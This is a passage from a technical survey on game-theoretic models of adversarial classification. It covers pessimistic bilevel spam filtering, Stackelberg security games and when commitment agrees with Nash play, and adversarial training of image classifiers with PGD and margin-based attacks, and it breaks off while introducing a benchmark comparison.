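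Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, aim for speed on large problems. They replace the pessimistic problem with a smooth approximation and update the filter and the attack together in small steps, without ever solving the attacker's problem in full. Their theory allows the attacker several best responses but again requires the attacker's problem to be convex. In tests across different spam collections, they report better results than with the optimistic rule for ties. An earlier version, *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025), included Ling-Spam among its four collections.

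Cao and colleagues, like Benfield and colleagues, look for points that satisfy necessary conditions for a solution, but such a point may not be the leader's best commitment. In Benfield and colleagues' model, the attacker's problem isn't convex, so the attack at such a point may not even be the attacker's best response. The filter's predicted loss can then be wrong even if the spammer sees the filter and has exactly the objective the model assumes.

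## Stackelberg security games and when commitment agrees with Nash play

A mail provider that doesn't know what spammers can see has to choose between the leader's filter and the Nash filter. People who schedule guards face the same choice when they don't know whether an attacker has watched the patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the choice doesn't matter for a large class of guard-scheduling games, because the best commitment is also a Nash strategy. Their proof assumes that guards can skip any stop on their rounds and that the attacker strikes only once. Classification probably meets neither condition.

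### Guards, targets and coverage

A security game has a defender, an attacker and a list of targets, such as airport terminals or flights. The defender has too few guards for all of them, and the attacker attacks exactly one. If a guard is at target $i$ when the attack comes, the defender gets $U_i^c$ and the attacker gets $V_i^c$ (c for covered). If not, they get $U_i^u$ and $V_i^u$. A guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker:

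$$\Delta U_i=U_i^c-U_i^u>0,\qquad \Delta V_i=V_i^u-V_i^c>0.$$

The payoffs are otherwise unrestricted, so the game is usually general-sum. For instance, an attacker may most want to hit a terminal that the defender considers minor.

Each guard works a schedule, which is a set of targets that one guard can cover together. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so a typical schedule there is a pair of flights. The defender draws an assignment of guards to schedules at random each day. The payoffs depend on this lottery only through the coverage $c_i$, the probability that some guard is at target $i$:

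$$U_i(c)=U_i^u+c_i\,\Delta U_i,\qquad V_i(c)=V_i^u-c_i\,\Delta V_i.$$

The attacker can watch for weeks and work out the coverage, but doesn't know today's draw.

The Los Angeles airport police used this model in a system called ARMOR, which schedules road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshals used it in IRIS, which assigns marshals to flights. By 2011 the Transportation Security Administration was testing a third system, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports. All three treat the defender as leader. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest this is because an attacker who sees the coverage needs to know only their own payoffs to respond to it. In the simultaneous game, the attacker also has to know the defender's payoffs, which is a less plausible assumption.

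### One linear program per target

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the leader's best mixed commitment. Applied to a security game, their method takes each target $i$ in turn and finds the best coverage that makes $i$ the attacker's choice:

$$\max_{x}\ U_i(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(c)\ge V_k(c)\ \text{ for every target } k,$$

where $x$ gives the probability of each assignment of guards and determines $c$. Everything here is linear in $x$, so standard software solves it quickly unless the list of assignments is enormous. The defender solves one such program per target, ignores those with no solution and keeps the coverage with the highest payoff. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk later merged these programs into a single one.

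Suppose there are two terminals and one guard, with these payoffs:

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 3 |
| Terminal 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

If the guard is at terminal 1 with probability $p$, the attacker expects a payoff of $3(1-p)$ there and $p$ at terminal 2. The program for terminal 1 maximises $-4(1-p)$ subject to $3(1-p)\ge p$, which means $p\le 3/4$. Its solution is $p=3/4$, with a payoff of −1. The program for terminal 2 maximises $-2p$ subject to $p\ge 3/4$ and has the same solution, with a payoff of −1.5. So the defender guards terminal 1 three quarters of the time and expects the attack there.

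This is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, since the attacker is indifferent at $p=3/4$ and we assume the tie breaks in the defender's favour. That assumption is harmless here, because at $p=0.74$ the attacker strictly prefers terminal 1 and the defender still gets −1.04.

### Why the best commitment is also a Nash strategy

Korzhyk and colleagues first construct a zero-sum game by keeping the attacker's payoffs and replacing the defender's with the negatives of the attacker's. The defender's Nash strategies stay the same even though its payoffs change.

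To see why, let $a_i$ be the probability that the attacker chooses target $i$. If the defender switches from coverage $c'$ to coverage $c$, the payoff changes by $\sum_i a_i(c_i-c_i')\,\Delta U_i$. In the zero-sum game, against an attacker with probabilities $\bar a_i$, it changes by $\sum_i \bar a_i(c_i-c_i')\,\Delta V_i$. These two sums have the same sign if

$$\bar a_i=\lambda\, a_i\,\frac{\Delta U_i}{\Delta V_i},$$

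where $\lambda$ is a positive number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A coverage that is a best response to $a$ in the original game is therefore a best response to $\bar a$ in the zero-sum game, and the reverse is also true. The attacker loses nothing by switching from $a$ to $\bar a$ either, because both spread the attack over the same targets and all of those were best responses already.

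In the two-terminal example, the Nash attacker chooses terminal 1 with probability 1/3, which makes the guard equally useful at either terminal (4 × 1/3 = 2 × 2/3). In the zero-sum game, the probability is 1/4, since 3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4. The guard is at terminal 1 three quarters of the time in both games.

As in any finite zero-sum game, the defender's Nash strategies in the new game are those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games, so the Nash strategies of the original game are also the coverages that minimise $\max_i V_i(c)$. This minimum, $V^*$, is 0.75 in the example. Korzhyk and colleagues call these strategies minimax, though they limit the attacker's payoff rather than the defender's loss.

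It also follows that the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that any Nash strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy of the attacker. Brückner and Scheffer had to worry about a provider and a spammer preparing for different equilibria. In a security game with one attack, the players' strategies would still form an equilibrium if that happened.

The last step, on commitment, assumes that "subsets of schedules are schedules" (SSAS), which means that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it. Suppose the defender's best commitment $c$ left the attacker with more than $V^*$. Some other coverage $c^*$ holds the attacker to $V^*$, so it must put more coverage than $c$ on each of the attacker's best targets under $c$. By SSAS, guards following $c^*$ can skip those targets just often enough that each is worth slightly more than $V^*$ to the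 attacker. These targets are then the attacker's best choices again, but each still has more coverage than under $c$. The defender therefore does better than with $c$, which contradicts the choice of $c$ as the best commitment. So every strong Stackelberg strategy holds the attacker to $V^*$, which makes it a Nash strategy.

At the Los Angeles airport every schedule is a single target, so SSAS holds automatically. Apart from borderline payoffs, there is then only one solution:

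$$c_i=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{V_i^u-V^*}{\Delta V_i}\Big).$$

The formula doesn't use the defender's own payoffs, so the police can choose the wrong strategy by misjudging the attacker's gains but not by misjudging their own losses.

The theorem is about which coverage to choose, but the defender's payoff still depends on the order of moves. In the two-terminal game, the same coverage yields −1 if the attacker sees it and breaks the tie in the defender's favour, and −4/3 in the Nash equilibrium.

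### Equilibrium coverage and guaranteed payoff

A coverage can be optimal in both models and still be far from the safest, as in a small game from Korzhyk and colleagues. One guard protects three targets. The attacker gets 1 for hitting an unguarded target and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3, and 0 if the attack succeeds. The attacker values the targets equally, so the defender's only Nash strategy and only strong Stackelberg strategy is to cover each with probability 1/3.

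| Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Defender's payoff if 1 is attacked | If 2 is attacked | If 3 is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 6/11 | 6/11 | 6/11 |

With equal coverage, the Stackelberg model predicts an attack on target 3 and a payoff of 1. The Nash model predicts a payoff of 6/11. Equal coverage guarantees only 1/3, which the defender gets if the attacker chooses target 1, perhaps because it is closest to the road. The coverage in the second row guarantees 6/11 whatever the attacker does. So a defender who plays the Nash strategy expects the same payoff that the safest strategy guarantees, as in the example from Aumann and Maschler.

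Under equal coverage, no attacker with the stated payoffs can expect a payoff of more than 2/3. This bound may satisfy a defender who mainly wants to make attacks unprofitable, but it shouldn't satisfy one who wants to limit their own losses.

### Schedules that tie targets together

Air marshals have to fly complete tours, so SSAS fails for them. Korzhyk and colleagues show what can happen without SSAS in a game where one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

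| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| Targets 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender strongly prefers that the attacker choose target 1. But guarding targets 1 and 2 reduces the appeal of target 1 faster than that of target 2. The best commitment therefore guards this pair only half the time, which leaves the attacker just willing to choose target 1 and gives the defender an expected utility of 9.5. The guard spends the other half of the time at targets 3 and 4, which no rational attacker would attack.

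In the simultaneous game, the defender has no reason to keep the guard away, because the attacker can't see it. The defender's only Nash strategy is to always cover the first pair. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. Against that same attacker, the defender would get −2.5 with the Stackelberg coverage. If the guard could cover target 2 alone, the Stackelberg and Nash strategies would no longer conflict.

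Such cases seem to be rare in random games. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 games with ten targets for each of many settings, computed a Stackelberg strategy for each game, and checked whether any attacker strategy would make it part of a Nash equilibrium. With one attack and indivisible schedules of two or three targets, the check failed in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as they added schedules. But they drew the payoffs uniformly at random, so the percentage is weak evidence for a defender whose payoffs have a particular structure. *Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for every Stackelberg equilibrium to be a Nash equilibrium in three-player security games, and bounds how far apart the two kinds of equilibrium can be when the condition fails.

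### Ties that the defender can't break

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that indivisible schedules can also sometimes prevent the defender from breaking ties with a slight shift in coverage. The usual justification for assuming favourable ties is that the defender can make such a shift, as in the two-terminal game. In one of the paper's examples, a single guard covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4.

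| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Target 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| Target 4 | 30 | −3 | −8 | 4 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the guard covers the group of three. The attacker expects $1-2q$ from target 1, twice that from target 2 and three times that from target 3. At $q=1/2$, all three are worth 0 to the attacker and target 4 is worth −2. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets 50.

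But target 2 is never strictly the best choice. If $q$ is slightly below 1/2, the attacker prefers target 3. If it is slightly above, all three have negative value to the attacker, and target 1 is the least bad. Either way, the defender gets about 0. The best outcome the defender can induce is worth roughly 8.8 and comes from setting $q$ just above 9/14, so that the attacker strictly prefers target 4. Guo and colleagues call this solution an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. SSAS removes the problem if the expected target already has some coverage, because the guard can occasionally skip that target.

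They also tested random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards. Depending on the setting, the defender could not attain the strong Stackelberg payoff in 18% to 38% of the games. In 4% to 14%, a different strategy would have achieved more. They call the payoff that small adjustments can secure a "utility guarantee", but it assumes an attacker who best-responds, so it gives less assurance than the guaranteed payoff.

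An adjustment that works in principle still depends on the attacker noticing it. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that mixed commitments often lose much of their value when the follower has seen only a limited number of draws.

### Attackers with several targets

If the attacker can hit two targets at once, the defender's best strategy to commit to may not be a Nash equilibrium strategy, even when each guard can cover any single target. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and two attacks.

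| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| Targets 2 and 3 (each) | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 does the defender great harm whether or not the target is guarded. If the attacker can see the coverage, the defender uses the guard as a deterrent, covering target 1 with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. All three targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, who hits targets 2 and 3 if ties are broken in the defender's favour, and the defender gets −5. If the attacker can't see the coverage, guarding target 1 has no deterrent effect and reduces the defender's loss from an attack there by only one unit, while guarding another target can reduce the loss by three. In the only Nash equilibrium, the guard never covers target 1, the attacker always hits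 it along with one of the other two at random, and the defender gets −12.5.

The proof for one attack fails here at the reweighting step. The Nash attacker hits the three targets with probabilities 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Multiplying by $\Delta U_i/\Delta V_i$ and rescaling to a total of two attacks gives 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4. The reweighted strategy is no longer a best response, because target 1 is unguarded and worth more than the others, so an attacker with two attacks should always use one on it.

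In the experiments, two or three attacks led to frequent disagreement across a wide range of settings. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a condition under which part of the theory holds again. Their defender places sensors in a network, within a budget and a limit on false alarms, and the attacker may take routes to several targets at once. If $\Delta U_i/\Delta V_i$ equals the same $\lambda$ for every target, then the defender's strategy in every Nash equilibrium again minimizes the best payoff the attacker can get. Commitment may still give the defender a higher payoff than Nash play. The two payoffs are guaranteed to be equal if the defender's payoffs are exactly $-\lambda$ times the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum after rescaling.

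### From guards to classifiers

To apply these results to classification, we can treat each possible attack input as a target and each classifier as an assignment of guards that covers the inputs it blocks. The limit on false alarms replaces the limit on guards. If the provider draws a classifier at random, an input's coverage is the probability that it is blocked. The argument below rests on this analogy and, except in one special case, is not a published theorem.

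SSAS would mean that if some available classifier blocks a set of inputs, then for any part of that set, some available classifier blocks exactly that part. A simple word-based spam filter can't do this. Suppose the filter blocks a message when its words' weights add up to more than a threshold. If it lets an empty message through, the threshold is at least zero. If it also blocks a message containing only "free" and one containing only "prize", each weight exceeds the threshold, and so does their sum. No choice of weights can then release the message with both words while still blocking the other two. Neural networks can separate inputs much more finely, but their inputs share parameters too, and retraining a network to release one input usually changes its output on others.

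In a mail provider's version of the game with tied schedules, targets 1 and 2 could be advertisements and phishing messages, and every filter setting that catches one would also catch the other. The provider might do best to commit to a laxer filter half the time, so that senders stick to advertisements. If the senders don't see that commitment, they send phishing messages, and the provider would have been better off with the strict filter.

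The special case comes from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio. The attacker picks one input $v$, earns a reward $R(v)$ and pays a fixed cost if the classifier detects it. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a cost for false alarms. The defender can use any classifier, and so can mix them to give the inputs any detection probabilities, which serves the same purpose as SSAS. Because the attacker can't influence the false-alarm cost, the players' best responses are the same as in a zero-sum game. The defender's Nash strategy therefore has the highest guaranteed payoff. It is also the best commitment, because the attacker's best response to any commitment is the worst one for the defender. This last argument depends only on the payoffs, so it would still hold if the defender had just a few classifiers to choose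 from.

The payoffs are restrictive, however, because the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. The three authors say that this rules out ordinary spam filtering, where a blocked message earns nothing, but they consider it reasonable for fake news or malicious apps, which do some of their damage before anyone removes them. They also point out that the defender's harm from an attack could differ from the attacker's reward without changing the equilibrium strategies. But the Nash strategy might then no longer have the highest guaranteed payoff, for the same reason that equal coverage doesn't in the game with three targets.

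Commitment can still agree with Nash play when the attacker sends many inputs. A spammer who sends a million copies of the best message is playing the one-attack game with all payoffs multiplied by a million, as long as every copy earns the same. But if extra copies earn less, perhaps because the provider blocks duplicates, or if the spammer has many different messages to disguise, each with its own perturbation set, the attacker chooses several different inputs at once. The reweighting can then fail as it did with two attacks. The common ratio that Lin and colleagues require would mean that blocking any message saves the provider the same amount per unit of the sender's loss. That seems unlikely for a filter that faces both advertisements and phishing, since a stolen password can cost its owner far more than the thief gets for it.

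A provider could in principle check whether commitment agrees with Nash play in a particular game by solving the linear program that Korzhyk and colleagues used. But the program has to include every attack and every classifier, and even with ten words, as in the 2004 spam game, there are far too many possible filters to list. The check is therefore feasible only if the provider severely restricts both the attacks and the classifiers.

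## Adversarial training as a zero-sum game and who moves second in it

A modern image classifier is a neural network with millions of weights, and an attacker may change every pixel of a picture slightly. There are too many possible networks and altered pictures to list, so the linear programs that work for guards and airport terminals don't work here. The usual substitute is adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to maximise its current loss. Its objective defines a bound on the loss for every attacker who stays within the perturbation set, whatever the attacker's goal. But running the training doesn't show that the finished network meets a useful bound, and some of the reasons concern who moves second.

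### One training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its true class. The set $S$ contains the permitted changes $\delta$, usually all those that alter no pixel by more than ε. The quantity $\rho$ is the adversarial risk with the error count replaced by $L$, a smooth loss that gradient methods can handle. The usual choice of $L$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class.

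A training step starts with the attack. The trainer holds the weights fixed, takes a small batch of images and searches for a damaging change to each one. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this case climbs the loss. It starts at a random point in the permitted range and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

Each repetition moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back into it. After about ten repetitions, the trainer holds the altered images fixed and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on those images. Danskin's theorem justifies this weight update when the loss is smooth and the worst change is unique, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights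 is then the gradient of the loss at the worst image.

For example, a linear classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the input (0.5, 0.2), which belongs to class +1, a score of 0.8. Positive scores mean class +1. The attacker can change each feature by at most ε = 0.1, so it lowers the first and raises the second, reaching (0.4, 0.3) and reducing the score to 0.5. The trainer then takes a gradient step on the logistic loss at that point, with a step size of 1, which changes the weights to about (2.15, −0.89). The attacker can now reduce the score only to 0.59. The same attack still lowers the score the most, because neither weight has changed sign.

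### The attacker moves second

In the objective, the maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses $\delta$ after the weights are fixed. This makes the classifier the leader and the attacker the follower. The game is zero-sum in $L$, and a network that minimises $\rho$ is a minimax strategy among deterministic networks.

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, proved that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium for networks of a given width and depth, and that the leader's equilibrium choice is exactly a solution of the training objective. The game and the objective agree because the attacker's strategy is a rule that assigns a change to every input, and the best such rule picks the change that maximizes the loss on each input separately. The existence proof relies on a continuous loss, a closed and bounded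 set of permitted changes, and weights confined to a bounded range. Without the bound on the weights, there might be no best network, since cross-entropy can keep falling as the weights grow.

Much of the literature describes adversarial training as a simultaneous game. Mądry and colleagues call their objective a "saddle point problem", but a saddle point in the strict sense is a Nash equilibrium, and the game may not have one when the networks are deterministic. According to Gao and colleagues, most earlier game-theoretic work on deep learning avoided this problem by allowing mixed strategies.

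The two descriptions can give different losses. The following game is an example from Gao and colleagues with one of its numbers fixed and 1 added to every loss:

| Classifier's loss | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 1 |

A classifier that leads with a single network loses 1, because each network has an attack that causes that loss. If the attacker leads, its better choice is attack 2, and the classifier answers with network 1 and loses 0.5. The duality gap is therefore 0.5. In the simultaneous game, the classifier plays network 1 with probability 2/3 and expects to lose 2/3. Gao and colleagues prove that for a finite set of images, the loss is always smallest when the attacker leads and largest when the classifier leads with a single network, though some of the three losses may be equal. A provider who computes the simultaneous value and then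 installs one fixed network may therefore underestimate the loss. To get the simultaneous value, the provider would have to randomise and keep the draw hidden.

### Training as alternating best responses

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats the training algorithm as a game in which an attacker and a trainer take turns. The attacker finds the worst changes to the data for the current classifier, then the trainer finds the best classifier for the changed data. The trainer moves second because the attack is already fixed when it responds. This reverses the order in the objective, where the attacker moves second.

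Balcan and colleagues show that this procedure can fail even for linear classifiers. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Within each class, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)$, plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the weights. The worst change to feature $i$ is $-y\varepsilon$ times the sign of its weight. They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, since the attacker can then erase or reverse the difference between the class means.

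Suppose a feature has mean 0.01 in class +1, ε is 0.02, and the current weight is positive. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 in class +1, so its mean there becomes −0.01, and does the reverse in class −1. The trainer's best reply is now a negative weight. The attacker then raises the feature in class +1 instead, which brings its mean to 0.03, and the trainer returns to a positive weight. The word "meeting" went back and forth in the repeated spam game for much the same reason. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough.

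The game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. In it, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by its mean, so the feature averages zero in both classes and carries no information about the class. The trainer gives the feature zero weight, and the attacker then gains nothing by changing it. Every Nash equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. Since a pure equilibrium exists, the duality gap is zero and the Nash classifier is also the minimax classifier. Alternating best responses can fail to reach this classifier, even though the order of moves doesn't change the game's value.

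For linear classifiers, the trainer can avoid the alternation by putting the attacker's best response straight into the objective:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\ 1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Each unit of weight now adds ε to the worst-case loss, and a non-robust feature never reduces the loss by that much. Balcan and colleagues compared this direct method with alternation on artificial data. The data had one robust feature that predicted the correct label 70% of the time and 2,000 non-robust features, with the same non-robust means and ε as in the example above. Averaging that many weak features gives an almost perfect classifier on unaltered data, but an attacker can shift them all at once. The alternating method reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack, while the direct method reached 70% on both.

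In a second test, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST collection, with ε at 64/255 of the pixel range. They took five gradient steps on the weights after each attack. After ten rounds, the direct method had a robust accuracy of about 80%, compared with 20% for alternation. (Robust accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly under attack.)

The gap between the two methods depended heavily on the number of steps between attacks. With one step per attack, they scored about the same, but a second step lowered the alternating method's score by about 10 points and a third by almost 20. Balcan and colleagues found the one-step result surprising, but it follows from the formulas, because both methods use the same gradient when the attack is fresh and the trainer takes only one step. With more steps, the alternating method does worse because it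 keeps adapting to an attack that is out of date. The method of Mądry and colleagues computes new attacks for every batch, so the cycling result applies more to training that runs for a long time between attacks. The cycling result also assumes exact best responses, which nobody computes for neural networks. It does rule out the general argument that training must approach an equilibrium because both sides keep improving.

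### Loss and errors

Adversarial training uses a surrogate loss in place of the classification errors that providers care about. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that the surrogate suits the trainer but misleads the attacker. If the network misclassifies an image, the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The trainer can therefore limit the number of errors by keeping the average cross-entropy low. But a high cross-entropy doesn't imply an error, so an attacker who maximizes it may not cause one.

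Their example has $K$ classes, the first of which is correct. With $K=10$ and a small offset of 0.01, the attacker can choose between changes that lead to these probabilities:

| | True class | Second class | Each other class | Cross-entropy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | right |
| Change B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses perturbation A, which the classifier still labels correctly. The trainer then trains the network on A, and the network may remain vulnerable to perturbation B.

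If we could compute the exact maximum of the cross-entropy surrogate for every image, the average of those maxima divided by ln 2 would be a valid upper bound on the adversarial risk. An average of 0.2, for example, would mean at most 29% errors. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. However, the bound may be very loose, and the network with the lowest bound isn't necessarily the one with the fewest errors.

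Their remedy is to give the two sides different objectives. Let $f_\theta(x)_j$ be the network's score for class $j$ before it converts the scores to probabilities. The negative margin for a wrong class $j$ is

$$M_\theta(x,y)_j=f_\theta(x)_j-f_\theta(x)_y.$$

It is positive if class $j$ beats the true class. An error is therefore possible exactly when the largest negative margin, over all wrong classes and all permitted changes, is positive (leaving ties aside). An attacker who maximises this margin will find an error if one exists. The trainer keeps the cross-entropy, which gives the bilevel problem

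$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\ne y}M_\theta(x+\delta,y)_j.$$

In the example, the largest negative margin is about −0.10 for A and +0.04 for B, so this attacker picks B.

The new game is general-sum, but its value still bounds the errors any attacker can cause. Whenever some permitted change causes an error, $\delta^*$ causes one too, and the loss at $\delta^*$ is at least ln 2. The adversarial risk is therefore at most the average loss divided by ln 2. This bound is at least as tight as the one from the zero-sum version, where the attacker picks the change with the highest cross-entropy.

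Using the margin as the loss for both the attacker and the classifier would be a mistake. Gao and colleagues claim that a network trained on the margin loss has the highest robust accuracy of any network with the same structure. Their proof wrongly assumes that the network with the lowest average margin loss also makes the fewest errors. Suppose a positive margin means an error, and one network's worst margins on three images are +1, −10 and −10, while another's are all −1. The first network has the lower average but gets one image wrong, while the second gets none wrong. Their theorem that an equilibrium exists doesn't depend on this assumption.

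Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA. It runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the most damaging result, so with ten classes each step takes about nine times as many gradients as a PGD step. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 and ResNet-18 for all networks. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best version saved during training and for the last one. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

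| Attack used in training | Unaltered images, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

Correcting the attacker's objective made almost no difference with 10 steps when the best versions are compared under APGD. With 20 steps the correction gained about one point, and an existing method, MART, had already reached 45.0% with 10 steps. The misaligned attacker is a gap in the theory, but these results suggest that it reduces robustness only slightly in practice on CIFAR-10. The correction had a clearer benefit towards the end of training, when the BETA networks hardly got worse.

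### Robust overfitting

The PGD-trained network's accuracy against 40-step PGD fell by more than six points between its best version and its last. This drop is an example of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while falling on new ones, typically after the trainer reduces the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute robust overfitting to the trainer gaining an advantage over the attacker when the learning rate falls. At a high learning rate, the trainer can't fit all of the attacker's changes, and robust accuracy levels off. They call this plateau a balance, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. A lower learning rate lets the trainer memorise individual altered images. To test this, they collected altered training images that fooled the network at epoch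 60, an epoch being one pass through the training data. Much later in training, the network classified most of these images correctly if the learning rate had been reduced, but fewer than a quarter if it had been kept constant.

Memorising these images does harm because they contain patterns typical of other classes. Suppose the attacker makes a picture of a dog pass for a cat by adding a faint pattern typical of cats. Training the network to memorise the altered picture as a dog teaches it that the pattern is a sign of dogs. Cats in new pictures have the same pattern, so an attacker can now turn them into dogs more easily. If this is right, the more often the attacker turned a class's training images into cats, the more often cats should be mistaken for that class in the test. Wang and colleagues found this correlation, which grew after the learning rate fell and was almost absent when the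 rate stayed constant.

They also varied the strength of the attack. Overfitting was worst at an ε of about 10/255 and milder at smaller and larger values. With a weak attack there is little to memorise, and a strong enough attack presumably keeps the trainer from memorising much even at a low learning rate. Following the same logic, they reduce overfitting by lowering the learning rate less sharply, strengthening the attack or adding a loss term that restrains the trainer. With a combination of such changes, they trained for 500 epochs with almost no overfitting.

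Robey and colleagues instead attribute overfitting to the surrogate loss, because it disappeared when they replaced the attacker's objective. But the surrogate can't be the whole cause, since Wang and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy and saw no overfitting as long as they did not change the learning rate. It seems more likely that the BETA attack is harder to memorise, though neither paper tests this.

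Overfitting also limits the guarantee that solving the game would provide. Even an exact solution would bound the loss only on altered training examples, not on new ones. The same is true of Brückner and Scheffer's worst-case spam filter.

### Searching for the worst change

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher peaks, though they conceded that isolated ones might exist. If so, a network that resists PGD would also resist other gradient attacks. This is good evidence about gradient-based attacks, but the bound in the objective covers every permitted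 change, including those that no search has found.

Robust accuracy measured with particular attacks is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the same images. Likewise, the loss on altered training images is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so dividing it by ln 2 doesn't give a valid upper bound on worst-case errors.

The gap can be enormous. Robey and colleagues also trained a network against FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. The last version scored 94% against FGSM, well above its 75% on unaltered images, but 0% against APGD. Training had apparently taught the network to defeat only FGSM, an extreme case of what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. APGD is usually a stronger attack than PGD, but in the table above, the last version of the PGD-trained network scored three points higher against APGD than against 40-step PGD.

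For this reason, testers now combine several attacks. AutoAttack runs four, and a classifier is counted as robust on an image only if all four fail. It is the standard test on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, whose founders report that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures in the original publications. They also invite attacks designed for particular entries, since new defences may become adapted to AutoAttack. Robey and colleagues ran BETA on nine of the leading CIFAR-10 networks of the time and got within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on each. This close agreement between two differently built tests makes it less likely that they greatly overestimate these networks' robustness, although both rely heavily on gradients.

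### Current scores

The best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 62.12% for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. Each pixel may change by up to 8/255 in CIFAR-10 and 4/255 in ImageNet. Bunzel also compared the leaderboard's networks with ordinary ones, which have no protection against attacks:

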